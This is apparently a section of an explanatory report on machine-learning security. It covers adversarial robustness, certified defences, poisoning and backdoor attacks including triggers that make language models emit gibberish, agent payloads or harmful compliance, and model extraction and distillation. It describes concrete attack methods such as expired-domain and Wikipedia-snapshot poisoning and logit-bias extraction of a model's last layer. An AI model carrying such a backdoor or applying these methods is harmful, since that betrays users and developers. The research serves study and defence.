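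### Would more data and computing close the gap?

More data and computing help. Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training to a very large model and a web-scale collection of images, and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. To reduce the computing required, they did most of the training on images shrunk to 84 pixels a side and used only two or three attack steps. Nearly all the ImageNet models on RobustBench had used no extra data, so there was much room for improvement.

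CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add synthetic ones from image generators. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train one network. With real images alone, its accuracy was 77.16% on ordinary images and 56.85% against a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% synthetic images, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results to formulas. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the main formula reduces to

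L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but E remains however much of either the developer adds. The formulas helped them choose better combinations of N and D. One of their networks was more than three times smaller than the previous record holder and, for the same amount of computing, about one point more robust. Their best reached 73.71%.

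The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, whereas their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. These estimates extrapolate very far from one family of networks, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Better designs could also change the curve. Wu and colleagues beat that 73.71% by about one point with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Such a small gain fits the prediction of slow progress.

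Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong to three people, who also often disagreed with the original labels. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced what looked like a different one. Excluding those images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. All three people were members of the research team, so the 90.46% is only a rough estimate of human performance, but the results suggest that 100% is the wrong target when alterations can be this large.

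Other studies have also found that scale isn't enough. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the robustness of adversarially trained models did not rise in proportion to their size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) lists research in which more data, deeper networks and wider networks each made image classifiers more robust, but reports that, overall, scale has not been enough in vision. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by an average of 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks were changes such as random noise, masks and altered objects, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would hold up against an attacker who uses the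 model's gradients.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest a deeper obstacle. They started from random noise, changed it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat, and repeated this many times. The resulting "cats" varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. If images that the network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog has one close by. Some of this variety must come from the method, because the search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. The comparison across 18 networks is better evidence. The generated images varied in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, though even for the most robust network they varied in far more than real photographs do.

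### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee for any particular input, because a better attack might always succeed, but randomized smoothing does. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

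A small change to x has little effect on this vote, because the noisy copies of x and of x + δ overlap heavily. Suppose that f gives the top label with probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label for every change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. If p_A is at least 0.9, the other labels share at most 0.1, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1,

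R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

In the proof, the worst case is the classifier f that would lose votes fastest as the image moves. This classifier is linear, with a boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For it, a change of length d lowers the top label's probability to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At d = 0.5 this is Φ(0.28), or about 61%, so the label still wins. At d = 0.64 it reaches 50%. No formula that uses only p_A and p_B can guarantee a larger radius, because f might be that linear classifier.

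The guarantee holds against any attacker, including one with full knowledge of the network and unlimited computing power, but it covers less than it may seem to:

- It covers changes measured by L2. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, gives an L2 length of about 6.1, nearly ten times the radius in the example.
- It guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius, but the label may be wrong.
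- It applies to g's true majority label, which a computer can only estimate by sampling. An attacker may also be able to make the vote so close that the system declines to answer.

Sampling also takes most of the computing time. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then 100,000 more to calculate a cautious lower bound on p_A. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while classifying one without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

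The noise also hides detail that the classifier needs, even though f trains on noisy images. More noise allows a larger radius but makes g less accurate, as these results on ImageNet show:

| Noise (σ) | Radius | Right and certified to that radius | Right on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 25 brightness levels (out of 255) to each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels to each of 1,000. These certified figures are lower bounds and the RobustBench figures are upper bounds, so comparing them directly would understate how well smoothing does.

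### Bounding the network's output

Another way to get a proof is to calculate the range of outputs that the permitted changes could produce. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. A verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the input.

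The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the two ranges gets −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up over many layers until the verifier can no longer certify a safe input. Exact methods avoid this by searching all of the network's possible behaviours, but as of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, they worked only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations. At that time, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

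### Must a robust model be less accurate?

Theoretical work after the 2016 "no free lunch" theorem produced cases where robustness has to reduce accuracy, which the theorem itself does not show. Bunzel credits Tsipras and colleagues with a 2019 analysis that found this trade-off to be inherent, not just a result of poor training.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that matches the correct label 90% of the time. It also has 100 weak features, each averaging 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature alone is nearly useless, but the sign of the sum of all 100 gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The attacker can shift every feature by 0.4.

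| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Uses the strong feature | 90% | 90% |

The attack moves the average of each weak feature from 0.2 to −0.2, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. To be right more than 90% of the time, a classifier must sometimes let the weak features overrule the strong one, and the attacker can exploit this. No amount of data or computing power removes this conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack.

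The example proves that a conflict is possible, but photographs may be different. People recognise the objects in photographs accurately, and small changes seldom mislead them, so most photographs must contain enough robust information to identify the object. Current training methods may be bad at finding it.

In practice, robust models are much less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same design, or a similar one where no figure existed. The robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, all under L∞ budgets. The comparison is rough because the models differ in their training methods and data. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) made a cleaner comparison by training the same ImageNet designs both ways, and found that robust training lowered accuracy by about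 ten points.

The loss of ordinary accuracy isn't fixed, however. When Wu and colleagues used a larger network and five times as much training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.31% to 74.97% and ordinary accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.76%. They also varied a setting that controls how much weight training gives to robustness. Raising it from 3 to 6 reduced ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points and slightly reduced robust accuracy too, so giving up ordinary accuracy does not always make a model more robust.

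*RobustART* (2021) reports that adversarial training with a very small budget, 0.5/255, made transformers more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but made convolutional networks less accurate. A budget large enough to turn a picture of a horse into what people see as a deer makes robustness conflict with accuracy, because a model that still labels it "horse" is robust by the benchmark's definition but wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images suggest that this already happens for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

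The evidence therefore supports a trade-off for current methods at the usual budgets, but not a general law. Researchers are still trying to reduce the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with nine others from the previous five years that address the same problem.

### Are small changes the right test?

Perhaps the most serious objection to all this work is that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a small L2 or L∞ budget. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or add a border. These changes are very large by either measure, though anyone can still see what the picture shows. The stickers on the stop sign and the code that researchers inserted into malware would also have exceeded any such budget.

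Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when changes slightly exceeded that limit. It also resisted some L2 changes that it had not seen in training, but there is little reason to expect its robustness to extend to a rotated picture or a rewritten program.

The usual reply is that small changes are the simplest version of a harder problem. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models, and Salvatore and colleagues described adversarial examples as a warm-up for making AI systems behave as people intend. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a classifier that fails against small changes can't be secure against that attacker.

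This is a good reason to use the test to reject defences that claim to stop unrestricted attackers, but a weaker reason for giving up ten points of accuracy to do well on it, since passing shows only that a model withstands small changes. A filter that fails the test may still be useful if its opponents only crop and rotate pictures, so a developer needs evidence about those opponents before deciding whether the robustness is worth the lost accuracy.

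## What can an attacker do through the training data?

An attacker who can't alter the inputs to a finished model may still be able to poison it by altering the examples it learns from. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but can send messages to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data. A poisoning attack may aim to make the model less accurate in general, make it get one chosen input wrong, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

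### Making a model worse in general

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked classifiers that separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the training examples near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it goes, so one badly placed example can move it a long way. The attacker looks for the example x_c, with a fixed wrong label, that maximises

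L(θ*(x_c)).

Here θ*(x_c) stands for the parameters that training produces when x_c is in the data, and L is the loss on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. Testing each candidate seems to require training the classifier again from the beginning. But the solution usually shifts smoothly as x_c moves, and Biggio and colleagues derived a formula for the slope. Against a classifier that tells 7s from 1s, the attack works like this:

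1. Copy a 7 and label it "1".
2. Train with this example included, and compute how L would change with each of its pixels.
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises L fastest, and update the classifier.
4. Repeat until L stops rising.

In sample runs with 100 training digits, one mislabelled digit with altered pixels raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A mislabelled digit with unaltered pixels did much less damage. The attacker knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues acknowledged was generally unrealistic, and 100 digits is a tiny training set.

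Large neural networks are harder to damage in this way because they can memorise a few odd examples without getting worse at the rest. A developer is also likely to notice a general loss of accuracy before deploying the model.

### Making it fail on one chosen input

Shafahi and colleagues wanted a network to get one particular picture wrong, using poisoned images whose labels look correct. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a certain photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and searches for the image x that minimises

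‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f is the network's internal representation just before its last layer. The first term makes the poisoned image resemble the fish to the network, and the second keeps it looking like the dog to a person. Anyone who labels it will therefore write "dog". Training then moves the boundary so that the poisoned image falls on the dog side, and the fish goes with it. The attacker never has to touch the photograph of the fish.

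The attack was first tested on transfer learning, where a developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network for a new task. One poisoned image among about 1,800 was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But this setting was unusually easy for the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

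When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer, the early layers learned to distinguish the poisoned image from the target, and a single poisoned image no longer worked. The attack then took about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded up to 60% of the time. That network also started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful attack with correct-looking labels on networks trained from scratch. It approximately solved the same nested problem that Biggio and colleagues had solved for support vector machines, which is to choose the data while predicting the result of training on it.

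### Planting a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to each copy and changes its label. The network learns the ordinary task, but also learns to assign the label the trainer chose to images that contain the trigger.

For handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner. It could make the network read any chosen digit as any other, failing at most 0.09% of the time, while the error rate on ordinary digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. On American traffic signs, the trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note, and it was meant to make the network read stop signs as speed limit signs.

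| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who checks accuracy on ordinary images has almost no chance of finding the backdoor, because none of those images contain the trigger.

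The poisoned images themselves are easier to find, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who checks. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put 100 mislabelled images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then ranked the whole set by loss, using a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

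Adding the trigger only to correctly labelled images mostly fails, because a network that can already recognise a bird can label it without using the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, using a many-step gradient attack normally used to fool trained models. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the ten classes. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that attacks with correct labels generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than attacks with wrong labels.

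### Could anyone poison a model trained on the web?

These experiments assume that the attacker can get examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could do that.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire, and anyone can then buy them and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

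The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose web addresses whose captions already contain suitable words. In a simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The trained model then mislabeled a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack got a chosen picture flagged as not safe for work more than 90% of the time.

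Wikipedia is harder to poison because editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. A malicious edit made just before Wikipedia copies an article stays in the copy even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this, and limits on how fast one person can edit would probably reduce the figure a lot.

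They searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

### The 250-document study

Before late 2025, research on poisoning a language model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on text mostly from the web) assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. For 36 of the models, they used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model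 trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other 36 were models of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice the standard amount.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text.

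The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

If the attacker had needed to control a constant percentage of the training data, larger training sets would have offered some protection. The table starts from the smallest model and extends both possibilities to larger models. The last row is hypothetical.

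| Training text | Documents needed at a constant percentage | Documents needed at a constant number |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 12 trillion tokens | 250,000 | 250 |

One person can write 250 web pages, but getting 250,000 into a dataset is a large operation that someone might notice. A developer who collects more of the web also gives the attacker more places to put those 250 pages.

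Larger models learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution of the poison by clean text. The trigger's rarity in clean text probably also matters, because training on that text then does little to undo what the model learned from the poison.

The pattern also held for attacks that didn't produce gibberish. The researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with text that switched from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number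 of poisoned examples needed.

The study's evidence is much narrower than the claim people often cite it for, that 250 documents can corrupt any chatbot. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions against extending the result to data theft, which the study did not test. The main experiments also left out the training that developers do after pretraining. When Souly and colleagues simulated this for the German backdoor, by training the model to answer German questions in English, the success rate fell to nearly zero. However, they knew which behaviour to remove, which a real developer usually wouldn't.

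According to Anthropic's own account, the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into the training data. The number of documents matters less, because an attacker who can guarantee that a developer will include one page can make that page longer.

### Harder behaviours and other routes

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant something more useful to an attacker than gibberish. The poison taught models to output a planted payload during command-line tasks when a trigger was present, and the models then went through the usual later stages of training. These are the success rates when the trigger was a rare string at a random position in the prompt:

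| Parameters | After pretraining | After training on example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 4 billion | 1.1% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 12.5% |

In the two larger models, later training made the backdoor more effective, possibly because the models first had to learn to do such tasks. The results varied widely, and those behind the last figure ranged from 1.9% to 22.4%. They come from poison that declared the behaviour. Poison that demonstrated the behaviour had almost no effect on the two smaller models in this test. Poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times its share of the largest model's data in the 250-document study, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred documents would be enough.

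*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied an attack that needs no trigger and uses text in public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for an unpoisoned model. Instruction tuning removed about 60% of this effect in the smallest model and more than 85% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

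The two 2026 studies differ on whether later training helps more as models grow, but they tested very different behaviours and used only small models. Earlier results are also mixed. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived later training, while most of those that bypass safety rules did not. In another, backdoors survived better in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them through pretraining.

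An attacker can also poison a retrieval database, a collection of documents that a system searches for text to give a language model along with the user's question. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded over 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question it targeted. Poisoning a database requires no training, and the operator can undo it by deleting the documents. It is closely related to planting instructions for an agent to read.

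Whoever trained a downloaded model may have planted a backdoor in it, which is the risk Gu and colleagues described. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) add the risks of tampered weights, malicious adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) and altered tokenizers (which split text into tokens), and they recommend cryptographic signatures. A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't protect users if the publisher planted the backdoor.

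### How well do the defences work?

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. The order is reversed for adversarial examples, where the attacker studies the finished defence. Going second gives defenders an advantage against poisoning, but an attacker can still plan around any defence that is already public, and the defender may not know what to look for.

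A dataset's publisher can release a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does. This stops the expired-domain attack on images that were clean when the publisher recorded them. Six of the ten datasets now have hashes that Carlini and colleagues consider adequate. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Looser fingerprints that tolerate resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's fingerprint.

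For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy for a day while trusted editors remove vandalism. Attackers could respond by choosing articles that few editors watch. Neither defense helps against an ordinary web page whose owner put the poison there from the start.

**Filtering the data.** Outlier checks find mislabelled images, but Turner and colleagues designed poisoned images with correct labels to pass human inspection. Text filters can look for improbable strings, but real web pages contain many of them. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that used gradients to design training text. This text taught a model a response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the data, so a filter that searched for the prompt would find nothing.

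**Detection in activations.** The backdoored traffic-sign network had groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was present. Several defences look for such differences in activations between poisoned and clean examples. Turner and colleagues pointed out that these methods had no formal guarantees and that it was unclear whether they could withstand an adaptive attacker. An attacker who controls the training, as in *BadNets*, can penalise any such difference during training, while someone who only contributes data has less control over the network's internals.

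In trigger reconstruction, a defender searches for a small pattern that sends nearly every input to the same label. Finding one suggests that the network may have a backdoor. The method works best when the trigger is small and fixed, so attackers can try to evade it with other kinds. Researchers have built language-model triggers from sentence structure, references to events after the model's release, and writing style, which is much harder to reconstruct than a fixed pattern such as a yellow square.

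**Certified bounds.** A defender can divide the training data into 1,000 parts by a fixed rule, train a separate classifier on each part, and let them vote. Each poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 600 classifiers vote "stop sign" and 300 vote for the runner-up, the attacker needs at least 150 poisoned examples to produce a tie, whatever those examples contain. But each classifier learns from a thousandth of the data, which lowers accuracy, and training 1,000 large language models is probably impractical.

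Later fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the Llama backdoor's success to nearly zero, while further clean pretraining weakened the German one only slowly. Gu and colleagues had already tried to make a backdoor survive retraining. They retrained the last layers of their American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, after which its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before retraining strengthened the backdoor, lowering accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a customer might notice if they had a clean network to compare it with.

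## What can an attacker learn or copy by querying a model?

An attacker who never touches the training data can still learn a good deal by sending a finished model queries and studying its answers. The answers may give away the model itself, which can be worth a lot of money, or the records it learned from, which can be private. (The substitute-model attack on image classifiers also copies a model, but only in order to fool the original. Stealing an agent's data by planting instructions in its input is a different problem again.)

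### Solving for the parameters

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. In 2016 most companies that hosted models returned a precise confidence value with every label. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used each value to write an equation for the model's unknown parameters, then solved the equations.

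The simplest case is logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. With two features, x₁ and x₂, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

The attacker wants the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. Computing ln(p/(1 − p)) undoes the conversion and gives back the score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so three queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | Score | What the score equals |
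|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b |

Subtracting gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 0.5, and the attacker never has to pay for another prediction. Rounding the confidence values to two decimal places doesn't protect the model much. The same queries then give 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49, and a model with these values would classify nearly every input the same way.

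Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, regardless of how much data it was trained on. The two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues tested took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tried. Copying each one cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. They also extracted a ten-class digit classifier from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts.

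A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, has no such equation. But each end point of the tree tends to return a different confidence value, so an attacker can work out the tests by changing one feature at a time and seeing when the value changes. For neural networks, the attacker trains a copy to reproduce the confidence values. Copying a small network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy matched the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When the service returned only labels, copies of several kinds of model still matched the originals on over 99% of inputs, but extraction needed up to 100 times as many queries.

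At five queries per parameter, copying a language model with 13 billion parameters would take 65 billion queries. That's a crude extrapolation, but it shows why nobody expects to copy a whole chatbot this way.

### One layer of a production language model

An attacker can still copy part of a production model by querying it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20.

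That layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are far more tokens than there are numbers in the list, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens. Each prompt's three scores would define a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. With a real model, the attacker collects the scores for a few thousand prompts and counts how many independent directions they vary in. The count is h, and the directions give W, up to a change of coordinates.

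The services returned probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, but they also let customers add a bonus to any token's score. An attacker could add a bonus large enough to put any chosen token among those few, then subtract the bonus from the result. The researchers found that the hidden dimension h was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

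The last layer alone is not enough to run the model, but the attack showed that a commercial service was leaking exact parameters through features its customers used every day.

### Training on another model's answers

A competitor mostly wants a model that performs as well as the original, and does not need the original's parameters to get one. The competitor can collect the original model's answers and train another model to imitate them. This is a form of distillation, which developers also use legitimately on their own models.

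How well copying works depends a lot on what the model's answers contain. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style well enough to impress human raters, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks those answers didn't cover. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, seem much more valuable. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an already capable open model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics after training on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini. Many developers now hide these traces or show only a summary.

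OpenAI has complained about distillation by competitors since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, as The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* relates. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are far larger:

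| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies. The US agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

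China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, telling reviewers at *Nature* that their R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted several outside researchers who saw no evidence for the US claims about that model, but it was published in July, before Anthropic released its September figures.

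Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, account metadata and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. It also has a political one, since its February statement argued for restricting chip exports to China. Traffic on this scale probably exists, given how many organisations report it, but the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much it improved the resulting models.

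### Why copying looks like normal use

In Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write such a prompt, so it becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

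Copiers can make the pattern hard to see by spreading their requests across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges in February average about 670 per account, a number one busy customer could easily reach. The accounts often belong to proxy services that mix in unrelated customers' requests, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to the US agencies, the companies also divide their requests among several providers, so no provider sees the whole campaign.

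Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept copies for training. Because these were ordinary customer questions, their wording could not show that the answers would be used for training.

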